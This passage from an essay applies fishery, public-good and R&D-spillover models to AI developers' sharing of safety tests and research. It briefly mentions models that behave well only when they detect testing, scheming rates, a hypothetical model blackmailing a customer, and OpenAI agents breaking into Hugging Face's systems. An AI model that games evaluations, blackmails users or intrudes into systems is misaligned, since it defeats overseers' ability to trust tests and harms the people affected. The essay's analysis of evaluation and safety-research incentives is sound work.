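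Only the first finding is a case of depletion. The faulty test cases, which affect at least 82 problems or about 16% of the set, would have caused trouble even if nobody had leaked an answer. The set was also public, so its problems could enter training data whether or not anyone used them for testing. A secret set avoids this but can leak through use. In the 2025 exchange, each company sent its test prompts to the other's servers. Prompts sent this way stay secret only if the other company does not keep them or train on them.

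The fishery model fits secret test questions better than it fits evaluation methods. Suppose three developers share a secret test set whose future use is worth 30 to each of them. One more run is worth 4 to the developer that makes it, but has a 10% chance of exposing the questions and making the set worthless. The developer's own expected loss is 3, less than its gain, so it goes ahead. The other two also expect to lose 3 each, which leaves the group worse off by 5. If the run also cost 2 in compute and staff time, the developer's gain would fall to 2, less than its expected loss, and it would hold back without any agreement, just as higher effort costs limit overfishing in the model.

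A secret test set, unlike a fish stock, does not replenish itself, so somebody has to produce every replacement question. This makes it more like a mine, and the formulas for a steady stock do not apply to it. The reason for overuse is the same as in a fishery, but restraint only makes the test set last longer.

Methods may also become less useful over time, though probably more slowly. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test, and Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of being evaluated affects how models behave. If descriptions of a method and sample transcripts end up in training data, later models could learn to recognise every test of that type, even with new questions. Developers could sensibly compromise by sharing their methods freely and keeping their best items private, but Anthropic's preference for open release carries some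 risk even if it releases only methods.

### Why evaluation is getting more expensive

Some testing is becoming much cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running benchmarks. They found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of about five to ten a year, but also that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had come from using more costly models. A developer testing whether its newest model is dangerous has to run that model, so it may not save anything when last year's level of performance becomes cheap.

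Testing more capable models also requires longer tasks. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This requires timing people on the tasks. If three people each attempt a four-hour task at $100 an hour, timing it costs $1,200, and timing a forty-hour task costs $12,000. A post on the forum LessWrong, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year. If task lengths had to grow at the same rate, the cost of timing each task would also rise about tenfold a year.

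METR has not kept up, although it added longer tasks in January 2026. Humans have been timed on few of the longest ones, and by May METR regarded any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Complicated systems also require more runs. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more when a test covers a whole system or several agents instead of one model. Even a single model takes many runs to measure precisely. If a model schemes in half of its runs, 100 runs measure that rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and halving the error takes 400 runs.

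Deeper evaluations also take more staff time. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, under an unpaid agreement, its capability testing consisted of five tasks and ten business days of access. The study of Anthropic's research took four people 11 weeks, or 44 researcher-weeks if they worked on it full time. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI would take about 100 researcher-weeks. These figures give an idea of how much staff time it takes to look beyond a model's answers and into how a company trains and uses it. They do not show that the same evaluation now takes longer, because the projects address different questions.

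Automation has the opposite effect. Anthropic's second auditing agent finished an investigation in about half an hour, so 50 investigations of one model would take about 25 hours even if run one after another. People still have to check the results, as OpenAI's grading errors show, and that work is harder to reduce.

### Sharing the cost of a test suite

Suppose three developers each value a suite of tests at 12. Without an agreement, none of them shares its suite, so any developer that wants one has to build its own. With an agreement, they build one suite and all use it.

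| Cost of the suite | Combined payoff, separate choice | Combined payoff, one shared suite | Gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 33 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 12 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 24 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the suite costs less than 12, each developer would build its own, so sharing saves the cost of two duplicates. This gain rises with the suite's cost. Above 12, no developer would build the suite alone, so sharing gives the three of them a suite they would otherwise lack, for a gain of 36 minus its cost. The gain therefore peaks at 24, when the suite costs 12, and falls to zero when it costs 36. If evaluation keeps getting more expensive, cooperation should at first become more valuable, but eventually some tests will cost more than they are worth to all the developers combined.

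It is unclear where real test suites fall on this scale. Developers build many tests for themselves, which suggests that those tests are worth more to each developer than the effort of building them. Long tasks with measured human completion times may be on the other side of the peak, since a nonprofit does much of that work.

The example assumes that one suite suits all three developers equally well, but the 2025 exchange suggests that it would not. If the two developers that did not build the suite each had to spend 3 on adapting it, the gain would be 6 lower at every cost above 3. Sharing would not be worthwhile below a cost of 3, the peak gain would be 18, and the gain would reach zero at a cost of 30 instead of 36. A secret suite might also lose its usefulness faster with three users than with one.

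The example also assumes that a second suite adds nothing, so it may understate the value of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic had already built their tests when they exchanged them, so they gained a second view of their models rather than saving the work of building tests. Suppose that a second, different suite is worth another 4 to each of the three developers, and a third adds nothing. When suites take almost no effort to build, the gain from cooperation is then about 12 instead of almost zero, because each developer can use a suite it would not have thought of.

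The developers should be able to fund the shared suite fairly easily as long as they can keep it from anyone who does not pay. If the suite costs 24, each developer pays 8 for something worth 12. A developer that refuses to pay gets nothing, and it would lose 12 by building the suite alone. Each developer therefore has a strong reason to stay in the agreement, just as it would if leaving meant being locked out of a shared cluster.

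This changes if one developer's suite would leak to the rest in a usable form. If the cost is below 12, only one developer then needs to build the suite. The combined payoff is the same as under an agreement, so the gain from cooperation is zero. But each developer would rather wait for another to build it. Suppose the cost is 3 and they cannot settle who goes first. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, each builds with a probability of one half. There is a one in eight chance that nobody builds, and a one in two chance that two or three developers build the same thing. Each can expect 9, the same as from a private suite, and the gain from cooperation is 6 again.

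When the cost is above 12, a leak does not change the size of the gain from cooperation, because no developer would build the suite alone with or without a leak. But a leak makes the gain harder to obtain, because a developer that refuses to contribute can wait for the others to build the suite and then use it.

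## Safety research as a stock that use does not reduce

When AI developers publish safety research, they add to a shared stock of findings that does not shrink with use, unlike the fish stock that fleets deplete. Economists would expect developers to add too little. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, explains that a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit.

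### The basic model

Suppose each of *n* developers chooses how much research to do and publishes all of it. A unit of research is worth *b* to every developer, whoever did it, so a total of *X* units is worth *bX* to each. A developer that does *x* units pays (*c*/2)*x*². Each unit therefore costs it more than the last, perhaps because it starts with its best researchers and most promising ideas. Its payoff is

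*bX* − (*c*/2)*x*².

One more unit of safety research has an effort cost of *cx* for the developer and brings it a benefit of *b*, so a developer choosing alone stops at *x* = *b*/*c*. The same unit is worth *nb* to the group, so the joint optimum is *x* = *nb*/*c*. When developers choose alone, each does only 1/*n* of the research that would be best for all of them.

Each developer receives *b*²(2*n* − 1)/(2*c*) under separate choice and *n*²*b*²/(2*c*) at the joint optimum. The difference is the gain from cooperation per developer:

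*b*²(*n* − 1)²/(2*c*).

As an illustration, take three developers and *b* = 2.

| Effort cost (*c*) | Research per developer, separate choice | Research per developer, joint optimum | Payoff per developer, separate choice | Payoff per developer, joint optimum | Gain per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 |

At every effort cost, the three developers lose 44% of what they could earn by cooperating, compared with 25% for three fishing fleets. Ten developers would lose 81%, and ten fleets 67%.

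Doubling the effort cost halves the gain from cooperation because less of the missing research is worth doing. At *c* = 1, each developer leaves 4 units undone. The first of these would be worth a net 4 to the group and the last almost nothing, an average of 2, so the loss is 8. At *c* = 2, the first missing unit is still worth a net 4, but each developer leaves only 2 units undone, so the loss is 4. The higher cost still leaves the developers worse off, because it halves their payoffs too. In the fishery, by contrast, a higher effort cost helps conserve the fish by discouraging days at sea.

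The result also depends on every unit of research being worth the same. Suppose instead that 6 units solve a problem and any further research on it is worthless. At *c* = 1, the three developers do 2 units each and solve the problem without an agreement, so the gain is zero. At *c* = 2, they do only 3 units in total without an agreement but all 6 with one, and the gain is 3 per developer. At *c* = 4, they would do fewer than 6 units even with an agreement, and the gain falls to 2 per developer. The gain rises and then falls, as it did for the shared test suite, and peaks at an effort cost of about 2.2.

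### Research that builds up over the years

Safety findings last, so developers can see how much research exists before deciding how much to add. If further research is worth less when the stock is large, they then add less. Each developer can foresee that its own work will lead the others to do less later. For example, suppose that for every 10 findings one developer publishes this year, each of its two competitors publishes 3 fewer next year. The stock ends up only 4 findings larger, so the developer has less reason to do the work.

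In *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* (1991), Fershtman and Nitzan showed that this response makes free riding worse, because a contributor can take advantage of others' future contributions as well as their current ones. If developers committed to fixed research budgets, they would remove this extra incentive, but each would still have the ordinary incentive to leave current work to others.

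Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2012) report that Wirl, in a later reply to Fershtman and Nitzan, found several possible outcomes in their model, and that they had picked the worst. *The Free Rider Problem*, the 2012 paper, then works out the full range of outcomes for a more general model. In each period, every party divides its income between its own consumption and a shared stock, and a fraction *d* of the stock disappears before the next period. Each party's choice depends only on the size of the stock, so nobody can punish a particular party for contributing little.

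Battaglini and colleagues compare contributions a party can take back with those it cannot. A developer can reclaim compute it has lent to a pool or dissolve a safety team, as OpenAI did with Superalignment, but it cannot take back a published finding.

The table shows where the stock settles if parties can take contributions back. The second column gives what the last unit in the stock is worth to one party each year, where *β* is how much a party values next year's payoff relative to this year's. The remaining columns give an example with three developers, *β* = 0.9 and a price of 1 per unit of research. The yearly benefit of the stock is its natural logarithm, so the last unit in a stock of 10 is worth 1/10.

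| Outcome | Value of the last unit | Stock if *d* = 0 | Stock if *d* = 0.1 | Stock if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | (1 − *β*(1 − *d*))/*n* | 30 | 15.8 | 5.5 |
| One developer with no others | 1 − *β*(1 − *d*) | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Separate choice, highest | 1 − *β*(1 − *d*/*n*) | 10 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Separate choice, lowest | 1 − *β*(1 − *d*)/*n* | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

When developers choose separately, a range of outcomes is possible because each developer's best choice depends on how it expects the others to respond to a larger stock. At the bottom of the range, each developer expects the others to cancel out anything it adds, so three developers build much less than one would build alone. At the top, each expects the others to help maintain whatever it adds.

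The range narrows when nobody can take contributions back. *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (Battaglini and colleagues, 2014) shows that it shrinks to a single outcome as *d* approaches zero, which in the illustration is a stock of 10. A developer knows that its competitors can at worst add nothing, so it no longer holds back for fear that they will undo its work. But the three developers still build only what one would build alone, a third of the joint optimum. The best outcome improves with patience and approaches the joint optimum as *β* approaches 1. A laboratory study, *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016), also found lower stocks when people could take their contributions back.

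In this illustration, doubling the price of research halves every stock in the table but doesn't change the gain from cooperation once the stock has settled. This is because, with a logarithmic benefit, halving a stock does the same harm whatever its size, and the developers' total spending stays the same. A higher effort cost can therefore reduce the gain, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending on how quickly the value of further research falls.

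Some research has a definite end point, such as a working version of a particular safeguard. In *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, Marx and Matthews study such projects when contributors see only the total given so far. If the contributors have similar preferences and plenty of time, and are patient or can contribute often, there are equilibria in which they essentially complete the project. This suggests that developers could fund a joint project in small, frequent instalments and stop paying if the total falls short. This approach would not help with open-ended research, where nobody can say what the total should be.

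### Findings that go out of date

A finding about one model may not apply to the next. If a finding is worth *b* in its first year and loses a share *d* of its remaining value each year, its total value is

*b*/(1 − *β*(1 − *d*)).

With *β* = 0.9, a unit of research is worth about 3.6*b* if findings lose 20% of their value a year, and 1.8*b* if they lose 50%. The gain from cooperation in the basic model depends on the square of this value, so the faster loss cuts the gain to about a quarter. Effort cost would have to fall by about three quarters to offset this. Rapid progress in AI could therefore reduce the value of joint research more than an increase in researchers' pay would, unless that progress also made each finding more valuable by raising the stakes.

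Obsolescence also weakens the protection that comes from developers being unable to take contributions back. Competitors can't withdraw their old findings, but they can let the stock run down by not replacing them. In the illustration, if a tenth of the stock goes out of date each year, one possible outcome is a stock of 2.8, about half of what a single developer would build.

The top of the range moves the other way, from 33% of the joint optimum when findings last forever to 49% when a tenth go out of date each year and 73% when half do. A developer that expands the stock has to wait for the benefits and bears that burden alone, but at the top of the range the others do their share of replacing what goes out of date. When replacement is most of the total burden, each developer's own incentive is closer to the group's. This requires the developers to expect one another to keep up the work.

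### When only the best or the worst effort counts

The safety that developers gain from research may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, the largest effort or the smallest. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out these three cases in 1983, and Varian applies them to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. The table shows each case for the earlier illustration of three developers with *b* = 2. The amounts of research are for *c* = 1.

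| What counts | Separate choice | Joint optimum | Combined gain, *c* = 1 | Combined gain, *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | Each does 2 | Each does 6 | 24 | 12 |
| The largest effort | One does 2, the others nothing | One does 6 | 8 | 4 |
| The smallest effort, if each trusts the others to do their part | Each does 2 | Each does 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The smallest effort, if none does | Nobody does anything | Each does 2 | 6 | 3 |

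When developers catalogue the ways models fail, the total benefit is close to the sum of their efforts, because every new entry helps. The same is true when they gradually improve a known training method. Varian assumes that each unit of effort costs the same as the last. Under that assumption, only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost contributes, and everyone else free rides. Several developers publish safety research, so it is probably better to assume that costs rise with effort, unless those developers have private reasons to publish.

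A breakthrough is more like the case where only the largest effort counts. If one developer finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is lying, the others do not need to find it again. The developer with the lowest costs should then do the work, but if each developer decides for itself, the work may fall to another that cares more about the result. Developers may also wait for one another. Varian finds that if they decide in turn, the first can sometimes leave all the work to the next, and the result is never better than when they decide simultaneously.

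Preventing a disaster that any developer could cause is closer to the case where the smallest effort determines everyone's safety. If one of two developers has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the other can't raise their joint chance above 90%, however careful it becomes. The nuclear industry has a similar problem with its reputation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years after the Fukushima accident, and that the Chernobyl accident strengthened anti-nuclear movements in other countries.

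When only the smallest effort counts, free riding is a smaller problem, because a developer that does less worsens the result for itself too. Each developer wants to match the least careful of the others but has no reason to do more. Trust therefore helps, although it could not help in the funding example at the start, where keeping the money was always better. Varian shows that the parties also reach the best equilibrium if they decide in turn, because the first knows that the second will match it. Experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, likewise found the least free riding when only the smallest effort counted and the most when only the largest did.

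When developers' effort costs differ, trust alone does not get them to the joint optimum. Suppose one of the three developers has an effort cost of 4 and the others have a cost of 1. The high-cost developer will do at most 0.5 units, so the others stop there as well, although the joint optimum is 1 unit each. Raising one developer's cost from 1 to 4 therefore raises the gain from cooperation from 0 to 0.75, and the others may do best to help that developer. If developers don't know one another's costs, even the best equilibrium is inefficient, as Barbieri and Malueg find in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*.

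Adding developers also tends to improve safety when efforts add up, because a larger group is more likely to include one that can do the work cheaply. It tends to reduce safety when the smallest effort counts, because the group is also more likely to include a developer for whom safety is expensive. Varian recommends a different legal rule for this second case, under which a party pays for a failure only if its own care fell below a set standard. Each party then also knows what level of effort to expect from the others. The American nuclear industry combines standards with insurance. According to Trout, an operator must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before it can buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, and the institute's inspections affect the operator's premiums.

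Producing safety research and applying it can be different problems. Research can progress as findings add up or as one breakthrough replaces many smaller efforts, but a published method does little to prevent a disaster if one developer does not apply it. A group could fund plenty of research and still fail because its least careful member found the results too expensive to use.

### How much developers spend on safety

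Little public evidence exists on how much safety research frontier developers do. Gan cites one of the few available figures, which is that Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026. This figure covers only one company, leaves out researchers' time, and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety.

A low share does not by itself show underinvestment. If three developers in the basic model each chose 6% separately, the joint optimum would be about 18%. But 6% would be enough if the developer captured nearly all the benefit itself, or if further safety research produced little. To test for underinvestment, researchers would need to know what additional work would achieve and who would benefit.

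Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, cites a survey of machine learning experts as evidence of a shortfall. In the survey, 70% said that safety research should have more or much more priority, compared with 68% a year earlier. When the question included biased decisions by AI among its examples of safety problems, the combined share stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that work on catastrophic risks is especially neglected. However, the survey predates today's models and did not ask respondents what they would give up to prioritize safety research.

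Trout's distinction between everyday failures and rare catastrophes is more persuasive. A model that invents facts annoys customers, so competition rewards the company that fixes the problem. A method that makes a very unlikely disaster even less likely attracts few extra customers. As evidence that developers neglect this kind of work, Trout cites reports that some have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after releasing a model. These reports concern how companies use tests, so they are only indirect evidence about research.

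Trout also distinguishes small improvements to known methods from exploratory research. Developers have spent years refining methods that train models on people's ratings of their answers, and a refinement can go straight into a product. Exploratory research has a large upfront cost and may produce ideas that competitors can use just as well, so he expects developers to underfund it most. If he is right, developers could spend a lot on safety overall and still spend too little on the research with the largest spillovers.

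Public grants can fill some of this gap. Trout also suggests compulsory insurance against catastrophes, preferably through one insurer that covers all the main developers. In the basic model, such an insurer would value a unit of research at up to *nb* instead of *b*, because a finding would reduce the claims of every developer it covers. But he acknowledges that an insurer would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its customers' existing products.

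A party with enough at stake might also fund the research alone. Blomquist and colleagues apply this idea, from the economist Mancur Olson, to states that have both the resources and their own reasons to make AI safer. In the funding example at the start, such a state would be like a fourth party that valued a published result at more than the project's cost.

### What developers publish and withhold

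The basic model assumes that developers publish everything. In the illustration with *c* = 1, three developers that each do 2 units of research and publish nothing get a payoff of 2 each. If they publish the same research, each gets 10. If they also agreed on the best amount of research, each would get 18. Publishing alone therefore achieves half of the possible improvement.

A developer in this model neither gains nor loses by publishing its own work, so small considerations can decide whether it publishes. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a blog post based on public statements and the author's conversations with staff, concludes that the main developers all keep some safety research to themselves. A former OpenAI employee wrote in July 2025 that the company does not publish most of its safety work. An OpenAI researcher said that it publishes most of its work on existential risk, but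 acknowledged that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Another former employee had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks.

Some generative AI papers at Google DeepMind had to wait six months before publication, according to an April 2025 *Financial Times* report cited in the post. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Two Anthropic researchers described a more open policy. One said in late 2023 that the company published safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said researchers were generally free to publish, but teams often weighed the usefulness of research against the effort of publishing it. All three companies have also published substantial safety research. The accounts are few, some are anonymous,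 and they predate the public calls for coordination in 2026.

Developers may withhold a finding for reasons unrelated to competition. Writing a good paper takes time, and a detailed description of a successful attack could help people misuse a model. *On closed-door AI safety research* says that ordinary reasons like these probably explain most unpublished work. But it also describes commercial motives, such as wanting to be the only company that can meet a future regulation, or wanting to hide a safety method that the company finds too expensive to use. The last motive suggests another effect of effort cost, since a method that is too expensive for one company may never reach competitors who could afford it.

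Developers may still share safety work more readily than work on capabilities. If a company's model cannot do a customer's job, a competitor can win the customer by showing that its own model can. If a model blackmails a customer, a competitor will struggle to prove that its own is safer, because such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI. Helping a competitor avoid such failures therefore protects every developer's sales. But developers might share freely and still do too little research, because most of the benefit would go to the rest of the industry.

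But some safety work does win customers. A model that refuses fewer harmless requests is more useful, and a company can easily demonstrate the difference. Other safety work also makes models more capable. For that reason, a commenter on the same post expects companies to withhold research on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check. Blomquist and colleagues see a general tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities.

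Experience with self-driving cars also counts against the argument. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, which the post discusses, people in the industry described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and gave this as a reason not to share crash data. Car companies must show that their vehicles are safe before putting them on the road, so safety knowledge may be worth more to them than to AI developers. Stricter AI regulation could make developers invest more in safety and share less of what they learn.

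### A shortage that is hard to see

Fishers notice when a stock declines, because a day at sea brings in fewer fish. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), another blog post, argues that this helps them to cooperate. As the damage becomes visible and overfishing becomes less profitable, each fleet may come to prefer restraint if the others also hold back. Using a lead in AI does not deplete it in the same way, and a competitor cannot see from outside that a company has neglected safety.

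The post is too optimistic about fisheries. In the models described earlier, fleets still have a reason to overfish after the stock has fallen, and large groups rarely sustain an agreement. But its point about information holds, because no one can count findings that were never made, and the benefit of safety research may be an accident that does not happen.

Accidents are the nearest equivalent to a falling catch in a fishery, but they are a poor measure of rare dangers. If adequate research kept the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and underinvestment raised it to 3%, the probability of ten years without a disaster would be 90% in the first case and 74% in the second, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that research was adequate. Smaller incidents are more frequent and therefore more informative. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the failure was obvious,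 but nobody could tell from the incident alone whether the company lacked the right research or had failed to apply it.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* suggests that developers would have less reason to race if they believed that racing made them likely to lose control of their own systems. Because safety research does not shrink with use, they would have to learn this from other evidence, such as demonstrations that powerful models fail in ways their makers did not intend. A developer may be reluctant to supply that evidence. A former OpenAI policy researcher quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

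## Joint research by firms that compete for customers

In the basic public-good model, a developer loses nothing when its competitors benefit from its research, but in a market it may lose customers. If a safety method makes an AI model more attractive to buyers, the developer that finds it can win sales from its competitors, and it loses that advantage by sharing the method. The classic model of research under these conditions is in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). They studied research that lowers production costs, but under some conditions their results also apply to safety work.

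### Research first, then sales

Two firms make the same product. Each chooses an amount of research, *x*₁ or *x*₂, and then decides how much to produce. The price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is their total output. Firm 1's cost per unit is

*A* − *x*₁ − *βx*₂,

so a unit of its own research cuts this cost by 1, and a unit of its competitor's research cuts it by *β*, the spillover. Research of *x* costs *γx*²/2, so *γ* measures effort cost.

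Let *m* be *a* − *A*, the margin on the first unit sold before any research. When each firm chooses its best output given the other's, firm 1 produces

*q*₁ = (*m* + (2 − *β*)*x*₁ + (2*β* − 1)*x*₂)/(3*b*)

and earns *bq*₁² from sales. An extra unit of its own research therefore raises its output by (2 − *β*)/(3*b*). Under separate choice, firm 1 weighs only this effect against the cost of the research. If the firms choose their research jointly but still compete for sales, they also count the effect on the competitor's output, (2*β* − 1)/(3*b*), and the two effects add up to (1 + *β*)/(3*b*). Solving for the research each firm does gives

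- *m*(2 − *β*)/(4.5*bγ* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)) under separate choice, and
- *m*(1 + *β*)/(4.5*bγ* − (1 + *β*)²) under joint choice.

Joint choice leads to more research only if 1 + *β* exceeds 2 − *β*, so *β* must exceed one half. If firm 1 does one more unit of research, its competitor's costs fall by *β*, which would raise the competitor's output by 2*β*/(3*b*). But firm 1's own costs fall by 1, so it sells more and pushes the competitor's output down by 1/(3*b*). On balance, the competitor loses if *β* is below one half, and firms that count this loss cut their research. They do more research if *β* is above one half, because the competitor then gains.

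For example, let *b* = 1, *m* = 10 and *γ* = 2, and assume that production costs start high enough that they never reach zero. The gain from cooperation here comes only from joint research, since the firms still compete for sales.

| Spillover (*β*) | Research per firm, separate choice | Research per firm, joint choice | Gain per firm | Change in price under joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 2.30 | +1.07 |
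| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 0.92 | +0.84 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 1.20 | −1.64 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 4.00 | 3.67 | −3.43 |

In this model, each firm does too much research at the other's expense when spillovers are low, as in the earlier fishing problem, and too little when spillovers are high, as in the earlier public good problem.

### A higher research cost

With *β* = 0.8, a higher research cost reduces the gain from cooperation sharply.

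| Research cost (*γ*) | Research per firm, separate choice | Research per firm, joint choice | Profit per firm, separate choice | Profit per firm, joint choice | Gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 16.16 | 17.36 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.22 | 13.20 | 13.55 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 12.07 | 12.21 | 0.14 |

Doubling *γ* from 2 to 4 cuts the gain by 71%, whereas doubling the effort cost in the basic public-good model halved it. The difference arises because a firm with lower costs sells more, so its next cost reduction applies to more units. A higher *γ* weakens this effect. At high values of *γ* the effect almost disappears, and each further doubling roughly halves the gain.

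When spillovers are low, a higher research cost also reduces the gain from cooperation, but it may increase the firms' profits. With *β* = 0, raising *γ* from 2 to 4 increases each firm's profit under separate choice from 10.20 to 10.94. Both figures are below the 11.11 each would earn if neither could do research. The firms are in an arms race, and a higher research cost limits it. For identical fishing fleets, a higher effort cost never raised combined profit, because the fish saved were worth less than the extra cost of the fleets' remaining effort.

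### What customers gain or lose

Joint research always benefits the two firms, since they could still make the choices they would have made separately, but it can hurt their customers. In the illustration with *γ* = 2 and *β* = 0.2, the firms together gain 1.83 from joint research, but their customers lose 6.98 because the firms do less research and charge more. With *β* = 0.8, the firms gain 2.40 and their customers gain 15.78.

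Firms that cooperate on research may be tempted to cooperate on prices as well. For *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 4, the outcomes are these:

| | Research per firm | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| Separate choice | 0.76 | 7.58 |
| Joint research, competing sales | 1.22 | 8.13 |
| Joint research and joint sales | 1.41 | 6.27 |
| Best for firms and customers together | 3.78 | 16.81 |

A cartel does the most research of the three private arrangements because it keeps more of the benefit, but it also sells the least. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin concluded that their example fits American and European antitrust rules that let competitors share research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues for a similar arrangement, in which AI developers do safety research together but still compete in their products.

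All three private arrangements lead to less research than would be best for firms and customers together, whatever the spillover, but which one comes closest to that level depends on the spillover. When *β* is 0.4 or less, firms that choose separately come closest. The 1988 article stated that the cartel came closest even when spillovers were small, but D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected this in an erratum after finding an inverted inequality.

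### How much of a safety result leaks

The case for joint safety research therefore depends on *β*. The erratum suggests that general research spills over more than work on a specific application, and that results spread more easily between firms with similar products. For both reasons, a new way of training models to be honest should have a higher *β* than a filter designed for one company's product. A commentary in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge generally leaks because competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer it. But developers keep some safety research to themselves, and selling a model does not by itself reveal an unpublished method used to evaluate it. These observations suggest which results have a high *β*, but they do not measure it.

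An agreement can also change *β*. Firms that share everything they learn, for example in a common laboratory, have a *β* of 1. Suppose the two firms in the illustration start with *β* = 0.2 and *γ* = 2, then agree to share all their results but don't agree on how much research to do. Each cuts its research from 2.63 to 1.43, because a result it has to share no longer gives it a lead. Each firm's profit rises from 12.31 to 16.33, but unit costs fall by less than before and customers pay slightly more. If the firms also agree on the amount of research, each does 4 units and earns 20, and the price ends up 3.23 below its starting level. Publishing left a developer's effort unchanged in the basic public-good model, but in a market, an agreement to publish safety results may lead developers to do less safety research unless it also covers how much each contributes.

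The same mechanism could help with capability research, which developers may want to slow down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, developers race for a commercial prize under a shared risk of catastrophe. If each published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace that maximises their joint payoff. Delayed publication would bring back part of the race. The paper also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the published findings too.

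Firms can do both joint and private research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two such firms. In the model, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and its share rises with spillovers. Shared information also makes the firms' private research more productive, so the two kinds of research reinforce each other.

The one-half threshold comes from a model with two firms and linear demand. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) studies the related case of firms that learn by putting products such as robots to use and may pool what they learn. In some markets, two firms that pool their data buy slightly less equipment early on, because each relies on the other to learn, while in other markets they buy more. The gain from pooling rises slightly with the number of competitors in one type of market, shrinks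 in another, and is negative in a third regardless of their number. Demand for AI services could likewise affect whether a safety agreement is worthwhile, even if *β* is high.

### If customers pay for safety

Safety work does not usually make a model cheaper to run, but the same formulas apply if it makes each unit of service worth 1 more to customers. They will then pay 1 more, and the developer's margin rises exactly as if its cost had fallen by 1. For example, a business that uses an AI model to answer customers' questions would pay more for a model that gives fewer invented answers, because it would have fewer complaints to handle.

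The courts can have a similar effect. *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) models several competing firms whose products may injure customers or third parties. A firm's costs include the settlements and damages it expects to pay. It therefore has two reasons to invest in safety, both of which appear in the condition for its choice of safety in the web appendix (Daughety and Reinganum, 2006). Safer products lower its own costs, and the lower costs lead its competitors to produce less. The second reason also leads firms with low spillovers to do more research than they would choose jointly.

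*The Influence of Product Liability* finds that shifting losses from customers to firms can change how much the firms invest, even when all customers know how safe each product is and how large the losses would be. In a market where firms offer different levels of safety, the shift makes both firms invest more, which is desirable for the less safe firm but wasteful for the safer one. This is an exception to a standard result, which is that liability makes no difference when customers are this well informed, because an unsafe product sells for less.

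AI customers are poorly informed and much of the harm falls on others, so suppose that customers pay for only half of the benefit of safety work. A developer must then do twice the work for the same increase in its margin. Because research costs rise with the square of the amount, this has the same effect on its profit as multiplying *γ* by four. With *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 2, research per firm falls from 1.75 to 0.71 when the firms choose separately, and from 3.13 to 1.10 when they choose jointly. Even the joint amount is less than the firms would choose separately if customers paid in full. The gain from cooperation falls from 1.20 to 0.14 per firm, so developers gain least from joint research on the harms that their customers ignore.

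The economic model depends on two other conditions that may not hold. First, the benefit of safety work has to grow with sales, which is true of reducing invented answers but not of preventing a disaster that a single copy of an AI model could cause. Second, a developer's safety has to affect its competitor only through shared knowledge and lost sales. If an accident would put customers off AI altogether, safety work can act like research with a high *β* even if the method stays secret.

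### A model provider and the firms that build on it

Most developers sell their models partly to other businesses, which adapt them and sell to the public. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market with one model provider and several competing downstream firms. One example is travel agencies whose AI chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The paper covers everyday failures of this kind and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk.

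Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for instance by collecting training data.
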